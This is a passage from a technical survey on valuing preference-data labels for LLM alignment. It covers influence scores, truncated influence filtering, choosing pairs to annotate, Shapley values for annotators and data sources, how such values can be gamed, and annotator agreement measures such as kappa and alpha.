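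That correction holds only while the similar labels stay in the data. Gradient similarity ranks all of them near the top, so removing the top 30% removes them together, which may be why it did more damage. Accuracy can fall to chance even when the removed labels are ordinary. If 650 of 1,000 labels favour one kind of summary and 350 favour the other, removing 300 of the 650 leaves an even split, and the reward model can no longer learn which kind people prefer.

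Fein and Aranguiz-Dias offer a different explanation, which they call speculation. They suggest that helpful pairs teach the model something new in flat parts of the parameter space, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix and makes little difference. Harmful pairs, on their account, contradict the consensus in steep parts, where the inverse Hessian matters more. If so, the two scores should agree best on the helpful pairs, but they agreed strongly on which pairs were worst and hardly more than chance on which were best. The agreement on the worst pairs also makes it odd that only one score beat random removal, though luck may explain part of that difference.

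The conjugate gradient method assumes that the Hessian stays the same, but the algorithm estimated it from a new batch of 20 pairs at every step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an exact inverse Hessian would be useless for finding helpful pairs.

### Training on low, middle and high scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also set the Hessian to the identity matrix, so their influence score is a gradient similarity. They trained policies with DPO, which replaces the gap between two rewards with the policy's implicit reward margin $m$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss.

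They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, for five passes over the training pairs. After each pass they scored all the pairs, split them into thirds by score and continued training from that point, using one third at a time.

Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, so the policy began to favour the rejected responses. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, but the average margin kept growing.

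The average margin and the average loss can both rise if a few pairs account for most of the gain in margin. Suppose four test pairs each have a margin of 1, which gives an average loss of 0.31. Later, one pair has a margin of 9 and the other three have margins of $-1$. The average margin has risen to 1.5, but the average loss has also risen, to 0.98, and the policy ranks only one of the four pairs correctly.

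Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring pairs overfit the validation set. Annotators are subjective, so the validation gradient only roughly matches what people want, and a pair that fits it very well may be fitting quirks of the validation set. They support this with a short derivation showing that if some validation labels are wrong, the measured score is the true score plus an error. The more labels are wrong, the less reliably the top of the ranking contains the best pairs.

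The derivation explains why the top third might be worse than its scores suggest, but not why it would be worse than the middle third. If the errors are random and normally distributed, the pairs with the highest measured scores still have the highest true scores on average.

Another explanation is that an influence score describes the effect of a very small change to the model. For the highest third, the loss fell early, as the formula predicts, and rose only after many more steps. The middle third may also produce smaller updates. The DPO gradient of a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so pairs that the policy has already learned have scores near zero and, as Zhang and colleagues note, end up in the middle.

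Whatever the cause, they turned the finding into a rule, the truncated influence function (TIF), which keeps pair $i$ only if its influence score $I_i$ lies between two cut-offs:

$$\text{TIF}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < I_i < \delta_{\text{large}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This differs from a biometric quality score, where higher is always supposed to be better. A discard curve sorted by raw influence would remove the highest-scoring pairs last, so it could not show that they do harm.

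### Two substitutes that need no gradients

Computing the influence scores of the 5,000 training pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that require only running the model on each pair.

The first is the loss difference. A developer trains a second copy of the model on the validation set and compares the two copies' losses on each training pair:

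$$\text{LossDiff}_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}}).$$

If learning from the trusted pairs also makes a training label easier to fit, the difference is positive. For a single training step of size $\eta$, $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and a straight-line approximation gives

$$\text{LossDiff}_i \approx \eta\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)^{\top} \nabla L(\theta).$$

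This is gradient similarity multiplied by a constant. In practice the second copy trains for a full pass, so the match is looser. On Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation between the loss difference and the influence score was 0.77.

The second substitute is the implicit reward margin $m$ itself, which needs no validation set. Its correlation with the influence score was 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B early in training but 0.06 after five passes. By then the policy had probably learned most of the pairs, so even pairs with large margins had near-zero gradients and therefore near-zero influence scores.

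The two substitutes make different errors, so Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if it falls in the middle range of both. After one pass, 78% of the pairs in the smaller of the two selections also appeared in the other for Qwen3-0.6B, and 77% did for Llama-3.2-1B. Using either substitute alone gave 67% to 70%. For comparison, two random selections that each keep 64% of the data would overlap by 64%.

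Scoring with both substitutes took about five minutes on Llama-3.2-1B, not counting the time to train the second copy, while the influence scores took ten hours. Influence scoring need not take that long, since Min and colleagues compressed the gradients of 100,000 pairs for a much larger model in about eleven hours.

### Selected, full and dropped data

The main experiments used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and 12,227 for validation. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after DPO, measured against the same model before preference training. Selection kept 64% of the training pairs for both models.

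| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both substitutes | 31,300 | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Selected by an outside reward model | 31,300 | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| All training data | 48,908 | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random selection | 31,300 | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Dropped by both-substitutes rule | 17,600 | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Validation set alone | 12,227 | 73.3% | 67.8% |

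Training on the selected pairs clearly beat training on a random selection of the same size. Training on the dropped pairs gave much worse policies than training on the full data. The smaller number of pairs cannot explain this, because the validation set is smaller still and gave far better policies. For Llama, most of the gain came from the loss difference. With the margin alone, keeping 80% of the pairs gave 77.3%, slightly below the full data, while the loss difference alone gave 84.4%.

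On Pythia-410M, a model small enough for exact influence scores, the truncated influence function reached 86.2% and the substitutes reached 85.2%, compared with 73.5% for the full data. Avoiding gradients therefore lowered the result by only one percentage point.

Language models, not people, compared all of these answers. Qwen3-32B judged those from the two larger models, and GLM-4-Plus judged those from the Pythia models. GPT-4 had produced the training and validation labels. The results are good evidence that the selection method makes policies more appealing to AI judges, but people might not see the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tuned their cut-offs, so some of the advantage over the other filters may come from tuning.

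### Flipping the validation labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the selection depends on a reliable validation set by randomly flipping between 10% and 40% of the validation labels and selecting the training pairs again. With 40% of the labels flipped, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% for the full data. Qwen's fell from 71.5% to 68.4%, also above its result for the full data.

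Some of this robustness is unsurprising, because random flips shrink the average validation gradient without systematically changing its direction. By the $(1-2p)^2$ rule for close pairs, 12,227 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 490 correct ones, and Min and colleagues needed only 50 to 100 pairs to find planted biases.

The rule also makes the selection less sensitive to bad validation labels, because Zhang and colleagues cut the same percentage from the top and bottom of each ranking. Flipping every validation label would roughly reverse the signs of the loss differences and swap the top and bottom, so the rule would keep nearly the same pairs. This helps when the validation labels are poor, but the rule also cuts the pairs scored as most helpful along with those scored as most harmful. The test did not cover mistakes that most validation labels share, such as a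 consistent preference for long answers.

### Reusing one model's scores for another

Zhang and colleagues argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. They compared the pairs selected for different models and found more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. This fits their argument, but some of the disagreement may be noise, since two training runs of the same model would also select somewhat different pairs. The overlap between such runs would be the natural baseline.

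A more direct test is to train one model on pairs ranked by another. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranking pairs by difficulty. They trained a model with DPO on half of the pairs, measured its loss on the other half and then swapped the halves, repeating this three times with new splits. They treated pairs with a high loss as difficult. Measuring loss on pairs the model had not trained on avoids a weakness of Wang and colleagues' ensemble, which had trained on the labels it was checking.

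Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, using four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found that the models learned the pairs in much the same order, from easiest to hardest. But the best cut-off differed between models. On a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. A developer who tuned the cut-off on the smaller model would therefore discard too many pairs when training the larger one.

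They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model benefited from this ranking, but slightly less than from its own. Similarly, the fingerprint quality score NFIQ ranked fingerprints in the same order for two matchers, although those at its poorest level failed far more often with one matcher than with the other.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that difficult pairs are simply mislabelled, which would make them bad for every model. On UltraFeedback, training a Mistral policy on the easiest half raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, while flipping labels that a reward model classified as wrong raised it only to 15.4%. They think that learning from difficult pairs requires distinctions that a small model cannot yet make. They estimated the different cut-offs by judging answers with a reward model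 and fitting a curve through ten runs per model size, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain.

Research on other kinds of training data is more encouraging about reusing scores across models. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used gradients from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose 5% of a collection of instructions paired with example answers. The chosen examples also worked well for training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, a model from a different family.

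Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten different mixtures of text. The mixtures that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss usually did the same for a 760-million-parameter one, even on tasks where the small model was no better than guessing. The match was weaker on two of six test sets, especially for the smallest model.

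These results are about whole mixtures, and differences between mixtures are much larger than the effect of one label. Khaddaj and colleagues studied individual examples, using image classifiers. The large network's own scores did not predict its losses well (a correlation of 0.21), and scores from a network 1,000 times smaller were only slightly worse (0.19).

Influence scores may depend more on the model for preference pairs than for ordinary text. In DPO, a pair's gradient depends on how strongly the policy already favours the chosen response, so a strong policy may have nothing left to learn from a pair that is still useful to a weak one. On present evidence, a small model's scores are a reasonable first ranking of preference pairs, but each model needs its own cut-off for pruning.

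### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All of these methods score labels that somebody has already paid for, so discarding one saves only training time. A developer who could predict beforehand which comparisons will be useful would also save the annotator's fee. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) suggests generating many responses to each prompt, which is cheap, and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 possible pairs to choose from.

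They start from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the expected reward minus the price of drifting from the starting model. For a policy trained with DPO on $n$ labels, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible value is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the policy's behaviour depends on each direction in parameter space, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each direction. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the entries on the diagonal. They also prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no other training method could do much better with the same comparisons.

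Suppose that there are two directions, and that behaviour depends on the first nine times as strongly as on the second. If a share $q$ of the labels informs the first direction and the rest inform the second, the trace is

$$\frac{9}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

An even split gives 20. Putting three quarters of the labels on the first direction gives 16, which is the minimum. A developer who splits the labels evenly would need 25% more of them to get the same guarantee.

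The exact matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues calculate them from the starting model instead, and prove that this works nearly as well if the starting model is close to the best policy. The chosen pairs therefore depend on the model, as influence scores do.

An influence score also uses the label, which does not exist until an annotator judges the pair. Before then, a developer can calculate the gradient of the margin, $\nabla m$, but not whether training will raise $m$, because that depends on the annotator preferring the first response. If the annotator prefers the second, training lowers $m$. The trace criterion therefore measures how much the policy could learn from a label, and cannot detect a misclick or a biased judgement.

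The two approaches can favour opposite pairs. The trace criterion selects comparisons that would change important parameters a lot, because its theory assumes that every label follows the Bradley-Terry model, with no noise beyond the ordinary randomness of choice. Zhang and colleagues' rule discards the pairs with the largest measured effects in either direction, because real labels and validation sets contain other errors. A developer could use the trace criterion to decide what to label and an influence score to check the resulting labels.

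In simulations that matched the theory, Han and colleagues reduced the shortfall compared with two earlier selection methods, by 4% to 44% against Dope and by about 60% against a version of ActiveDPO. They then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews on only 175 comparisons. Their choice of pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift than taking the first pairs available.

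Their largest test used 160,800 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and Pythia-2.8B. They trained policies on a selected 50% or 60% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with the responses that Anthropic's annotators had chosen. These policies won more often than policies trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the file. A random sample would have been a safer control, because the start of a file may contain a different mix of prompts from the rest. The starting model had also trained on the chosen response from every pair, so the selection drew indirectly on labels that a developer would not have when deciding which pairs to send to annotators.

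## Shapley values for nine sources of preference data

Influence scores help a developer decide which labels to keep. A developer who buys labels from several annotators or vendors may also want to know how much each supplier contributed, for instance to decide what to pay them. Leave-one-out effects can give overlapping suppliers no credit, as they did with overlapping labels. The Shapley value avoids this problem by also counting what a supplier adds to smaller groups. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

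### Three annotators

Suppose annotators A, B and C each label a batch of preference pairs, and a developer trains a separate reward model on each combination of batches. With no labels, reward accuracy is 50%. A's or B's labels alone raise it to 60%, and using both still gives 60% because the model learns the same things from each. C's labels alone give 58%. Combining C's labels with A's, B's or both gives 68%.

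The utility function $v$ assigns one of these accuracies to each combination. If the annotators join one at a time, each annotator's Shapley value is the number of points that accuracy gains when they join, averaged over all six possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 8 |
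| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 8 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ annotators, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before annotator $i$. For A, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ is B alone, 1/6 when $S$ is C alone and 1/3 when $S$ is B and C together. A's gains in these four cases are 10, 0, 10 and 0, and weighting them by the fractions again gives 5.

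The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. An annotator who never changes the accuracy gets zero (the null player axiom). Annotators who are interchangeable, like A and B, get equal values (symmetry). The values add up to the total gain, here 18 points (efficiency). If the utility is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on coding questions and on safety questions, each annotator's value is the sum of their values for the two measures (additivity).

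The leave-one-out effects in this example are 0 for A, 0 for B and 8 for C. They satisfy every axiom except efficiency, because they add up to only 8 of the 18 points.

Shapley values are a more sensible basis for payment than leave-one-out effects. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) divides a sum of money among data providers in proportion to their Shapley values. With \$1,800 to share, A and B would get \$500 each and C would get \$800. Dividing the money in proportion to leave-one-out effects would give C all of it, even though removing both A and B would reduce accuracy to 58%.

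Deciding which annotators to remove is harder. The leave-one-out effects correctly predict that the developer can drop either A or B without losing accuracy, but dropping both would lower it by 10 points. A's Shapley value of 5 wrongly suggests that dropping A alone would lower accuracy. Both methods also rank C highest, although A or B would give a better reward model if the developer could afford only one annotator.

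The Shapley value has drawbacks even as a basis for payment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored annotators will tend to label at random to save effort, which is a reason to link pay to quality. But A's value would be 10 if the developer had not also hired B, so a careful annotator can lose half their pay because a colleague received similar prompts. Values can also be negative. If three annotators had values of 6, 6 and −2 and there were \$1,000 to share, the third would owe \$200.

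### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data and called the result Data Shapley. They used it to value both single examples and whole sources of data. To test it on single examples, they mislabelled 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. They then inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. They found the mistakes sooner with Shapley values than with leave-one-out effects, which did about as badly as random inspection on two of the three tasks.

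Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres as sources of patient data for predicting colon cancer. The centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this unusual pattern explains the negative value. A source can apparently lower a model's accuracy even if its data are correct.

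Computing an exact Shapley value requires the utility of every subset, and each new example doubles the number of subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples. In each order, they add one example at a time, retrain the model and record the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on all the data, they stop adding examples and count the remaining contributions as zero. They call this method truncated Monte Carlo sampling.

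Sampling is still expensive. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, show that an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if the number of sampled orders $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $r$ is the range of an example's possible contributions. For an error of at most a twentieth of that range with 95% confidence, 738 orders are enough. Without truncation, each order takes as many training runs as there are examples, so the 6,766 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference would take about 5 million. Shapley values for single preference labels are out of reach by this route, but a dataset with only a few sources is more manageable.

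### Nine training runs instead of 511

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) values nine sources within UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4. It groups the preference pairs by the source of their prompts. Four sources are parts of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. The others are Evol-Instruct, FalseQA, ShareGPT, TruthfulQA and UltraChat. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response counts as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

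Nine sources have $2^9 - 1 = 511$ non-empty subsets, and the usual approach would train a policy on each. Tamine and colleagues show that nine policies, one per source, can be enough. Their argument applies to DPO and related methods, including identity preference optimization (IPO), which they used for most experiments.

All these methods compare the policy being trained, $\pi$, with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let

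$$f(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

be the amount by which training shifts the log-probability of response $y$. The loss on a source is the average over its preference pairs of

$$g\big(\beta\,[f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)]\big),$$

where $g(t)$ is $-\log\sigma(t)$ for DPO and $(t-\tfrac12)^2$ for IPO. This expression depends on the reference model only through $f$. The best shift for source $i$, written $f_i$, is therefore the same whichever model training starts from.

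Now train on the sources one after another, with each finished policy serving as the starting point and reference for the next. If every stage reaches the exact minimum of its loss, the shifts simply add up. After training on sources 1 and 2,

$$\log \pi_{12}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + f_1(x,y) + f_2(x,y) - c(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The term $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is the same for every response to a prompt. The order of the sources makes no difference, because addition gives the same result in any order.

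A policy $\pi_i$ trained on source $i$ alone reveals $f_i$, again up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For any subset $S$ of the sources, one can therefore calculate

$$s_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big].$$

These scores rank the responses to each prompt exactly as a policy trained on all the sources in $S$ would.

With only two responses, the calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose the original model gives odds of 1 to 2 for a correct answer against a wrong one. Training on source 1 alone doubles the odds to 1 to 1, and training on source 2 alone triples them to 3 to 2. We can then calculate, without training on both sources, that doing so would multiply the original odds by six, giving 3 to 1.

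The shortcut reduces training to nine runs, one per source. Exact Shapley values still require the utility of all 512 subsets, including the empty one, but after training, each utility takes only some arithmetic on stored scores. With 30 sources there would be 30 training runs but about a billion subsets, so a developer would have to combine the shortcut with sampling.

### Testing the shortcut

The proof assumes that training reaches an exact minimum, which real training does not. It also assumes that each source's data determine the relative scores of all responses to all prompts. A set of coding questions cannot determine the scores of answers to history questions, so what a policy learns about history depends on how the network generalises. The shortcut therefore needs an empirical test.

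Tamine and colleagues trained four language models, the smallest of which has 135 million parameters, on sets of three, six and nine sources of preference data, in three different orders. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses for each of 512 held-out pairs. The distance between two policies is the average absolute difference between their gaps.

Retraining noise was the average distance between three policies trained on the same sources in the same order, with different random seeds. In every test, changing the order moved the policy by at most twice that noise. The scores calculated from the single-source policies were also within twice the noise of those from a policy trained on the whole set. The tests used IPO, and a smaller set of tests with DPO gave similar results.

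This is less reassuring if retraining noise is large compared with the contribution of one source. For the smallest model and all nine sources, the largest retraining noise was 0.90, enough to change the odds between two responses by a factor of about 2.5. Adding one source could well have a smaller effect.

Each source's Shapley value averages 256 such effects over many prompts, which should cancel some of the error. But all 256 calculations use the same nine trained policies, so an unlucky training run for one source affects all of them. Tamine and colleagues did not compare their Shapley values with values obtained by retraining on every subset. With three sources, that comparison would need only seven policies.

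Developers also usually pool their sources and train once, which can give a different result from training on each in turn, even with perfect optimisation. Suppose the original model gives odds of 1 to 3 for a correct answer, and one source doubles them to 2 to 3. If a second source is an exact copy of the first, training on the two in turn doubles the odds again, to 4 to 3, and the policy now favours the correct answer. Training on the pooled data leaves the odds at 2 to 3, because duplicating every pair does not change the average loss. Sequential training can therefore give redundant sources more credit than an ordinary training run would.

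In a check on the smallest model, the sequential and pooled policies differed modestly. The distance between them was 1.20 to 1.43 times the distance due to retraining noise, and they ranked 1.3% of held-out pairs differently with three sources and 3.0% with nine. These nine sources are not copies of one another, so the check provides little evidence about heavily duplicated data.

### What the nine sources contributed

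To turn the scores into a utility, Tamine and colleagues had the original model write 16 responses to each held-out prompt, each at most 64 tokens long. For every subset $S$ of sources, they selected the response to each prompt that had the highest $s_S$. A reward model then scored the selected responses, and the average score was the subset's utility. They did this with three reward models: a small version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM, and UltraRM, which is from the team that built UltraFeedback.

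With Qwen2.5 as the original model, sources with a large positive value under one of the three reward models tended to have positive values under the other two. Several sources, including most of the four FLAN sources, had values close to zero. Under UltraRM, the values for ShareGPT and UltraChat differed clearly from the rest. The agreement between the reward models makes it less likely that the values reflect one model's quirks, but reward models can share biases.

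Each Shapley value describes a whole source. Tamine and colleagues kept the sources at their different sizes, so a high value may reflect many ordinary labels or a few very good ones. Dividing a source's value by its number of labels would not give the value of any particular label. In principle, each label could count as its own source, but that would take one training run per label, and the shortcut would have to add up thousands of approximate shifts.

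The utility also measures only how well a combination of sources selects among the 16 candidates. If a source trains the policy to give a kind of answer that the original model never produces, none of the candidates will contain it and the source gets no credit. Nor does a source get credit for effects that show only in long answers. Letting each combination write its own answers would require next-token probabilities, and calculating those from $s_S$ means adding up the scores of all possible continuations. Multiplying the single-source policies' next-token probabilities is much easier but generally gives a different distribution.

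Each utility is a reward model's score, so a high Shapley value means that a source helps select responses that the model scores highly. Those responses may not be the ones that serve users best.

### When high values select poor data

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that keeping the sources or examples with the highest Shapley values is sometimes no better than guessing. Nine Shapley values summarise 511 utilities, one for each non-empty combination of sources, so very different utility functions can produce exactly the same values.

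In their example, three suppliers provide data for a test with three equal parts. In one case, each supplier covers a different part. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 both cover the first two parts and supplier 3 covers the last. Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a developer can't use the values to tell which case applies. A developer who can afford only two suppliers will score 2/3 with any pair in the first case. In the second, suppliers 1 and 2 together score 2/3, while either of them with supplier 3 scores 1.

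The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible utility functions, and Shapley values often work better with real ones. Wang and colleagues also proved that Shapley values select the best subset when the data divide into good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility, and the developer keeps as many examples as there are good ones. These conditions fit a dataset with some mislabelled examples fairly well.

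Their experiments with logistic regression fit the theory. On clean data, selecting the examples with the highest Shapley values did only slightly better than random selection, and sometimes worse. After they flipped a large share of the labels, Shapley selection matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. They measured performance on the same validation set they had used to calculate the values, so the gain on new data may be smaller. For preference data, these results suggest that Shapley values would be more useful for finding wrong labels than for choosing among correct ones.

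Wang and colleagues identified another favourable case, in which the utility depends only on the sum of the examples' weights and never falls as that sum rises. Tamine and colleagues' calculation has this form for a single prompt with two candidate responses. Each source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the better response, and the policy selects that response once the total is above zero. But the calculation loses this form when averaged over hundreds of prompts, because two sources may help with the same prompts or with different ones.

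Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, based a selection method called NASH on this difference between one test item and many. They calculate separate Shapley values for each validation example, or for groups of similar ones, and combine them with functions that flatten out as the total grows, so data get less credit for helping with examples the selection already covers.

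Suppose A and B each have a value of 4 on safety questions and 0 on coding questions, while C has 0 on safety and 1 on coding. Adding the values gives A and B a total of 8, and A and C a total of 5. If we instead take the square root of each pair's total on each kind of question before adding, A and B score $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, while A and C score $\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{1} = 3$. A and C now score higher because together they cover both kinds of question. Tian and colleagues report that NASH substantially improved selection across various datasets and models, with little extra computation once the Shapley values were available.

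### Who chooses the utility?

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, make a more basic objection. Semivalues are a family of averages, including the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect, that differ in how much weight they give to subsets of each size. All of them need a utility function, and several choices that hardly matter for training the final model can change the utility greatly. A person calculating the values can make these choices in good faith without a principled reason for them, or in bad faith to favour a particular supplier.

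One such choice is how to treat very small subsets. A model trained on three examples may be meaningless, so an analyst might reasonably count it as untrained, but there is no obvious minimum size. Widely used data valuation software ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default.

In the example with three annotators, suppose the developer decides that a single annotator's labels are too few to train a reward model, and gives each single-annotator model the untrained accuracy of 50%. The Shapley values change from 5, 5 and 8 to 4.67, 4.67 and 8.67. C's share of the \$1,800 rises from \$800 to \$867, though the labels and the final reward model haven't changed.

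Each source's contribution also depends on the scale chosen to measure performance. Suppose one source cuts the mean squared error from 16 to 9 and the next cuts it from 9 to 4, for contributions of 7 and 5. Measured by the square root of that error, which ranks models in the same order, both contributions are 1. For classifiers, analysts also have to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

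Diehl and Wilson varied these choices one at a time on three classification and two regression datasets, using simple models. They scaled the payouts to average 1. In a credit dataset, changing the rule for small subsets could move the median person's payout by about 5, and some payouts by as much as 15. Across all the datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of examples were in the lowest-ranked tenth under some settings but not others. If a developer discarded the lowest tenth, an arbitrary setting would therefore determine whether those examples were kept.

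Manipulating the values also takes little extra computation. Training models on many subsets takes the most, and an analyst can often reuse the results while trying different rules. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms that find the rule most favourable to a chosen group, with little more computation than the original values required.

Leave-one-out effects are less sensitive to some of these choices. They use only the full dataset and subsets with one item missing, so rules for small subsets do not affect them, and taking the square root of the squared error does not change their ranking. In the annotator example they stay at 0, 0 and 8, so A and B still get no credit. The effects still depend on the test set and the performance measure.

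*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity on eight small datasets. It ranked training examples by Shapley value twice, first with accuracy as the utility and then with the F1 score, another common measure for classifiers. The rank correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples ranked high under one utility tended to rank low under the other. Banzhaf values, which give every subset equal weight, were more stable on seven of the eight datasets. But they do not generally add up to the total gain, so they are less natural for dividing a payment.

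The usual reply is that the value of data is meant to depend on how the data is used. Ghorbani and Zou wrote in 2019 that it depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, and considered this reasonable. The paper on the nine preference sources likewise defines each value relative to a chosen utility.

That can be an advantage with preference data. Suppose one source has a value of 6 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another has 2 and 4. If helpfulness has weight $\nu$ and harmlessness $1-\nu$, additivity gives the first source a value of $1+5\nu$ and the second $4-2\nu$. The first is worth more whenever $\nu$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). A developer who has openly decided how to balance the two aims therefore has a good reason for the resulting ranking.

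This reply works for choices that express a real priority, but nobody has a considered view on whether a subset becomes meaningful at five examples or at fifty. Declaring the utility before calculating any values would at least stop a developer from later picking the rule that suits a favoured vendor. Reporting the values under other reasonable rules would show whether the choice matters. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues did part of this by using three reward models, though they kept the 16 candidates and the length limit fixed.

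Declaring the utility does not stop annotators from gaming the values. If A opens a second account and submits the same labels again, three accounts split the 10 points that A and B used to share. A's two accounts together earn 6.67 points, or \$667 instead of \$500, while B's payment falls from \$500 to \$333. A earns more without giving the developer any new information. Ghorbani and Zou do not recommend paying people exactly by their Data Shapley values, which also leave out considerations such as privacy.

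## Annotator agreement as a stand-in for usefulness

Annotator agreement can be measured without the trained model and trusted validation set that influence scores and Shapley values require. A developer gives each preference pair to several people and keeps the pairs on which they choose the same response. Many teams filter their data this way. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label every item in a benchmark of text, image, video and audio preferences, and discarded 15% of the items because the labels conflicted.

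In biometric terms, agreement measures fidelity at best, but developers use it as if it measured utility. Whether that works depends on why people disagree and how else the developer could have used the extra labels.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Some of it is luck, since two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

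$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators chose at random but kept their own overall frequencies for each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If both groups picked the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is only 0.26.

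Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. Two annotators checked 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use a remembered preference. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another question, both annotators gave the same answer every time, so the formula divided zero by zero and kappa was undefined.

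Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also treat the difference between "much better" and "slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than a reversed preference, as weighted kappa does for two annotators.

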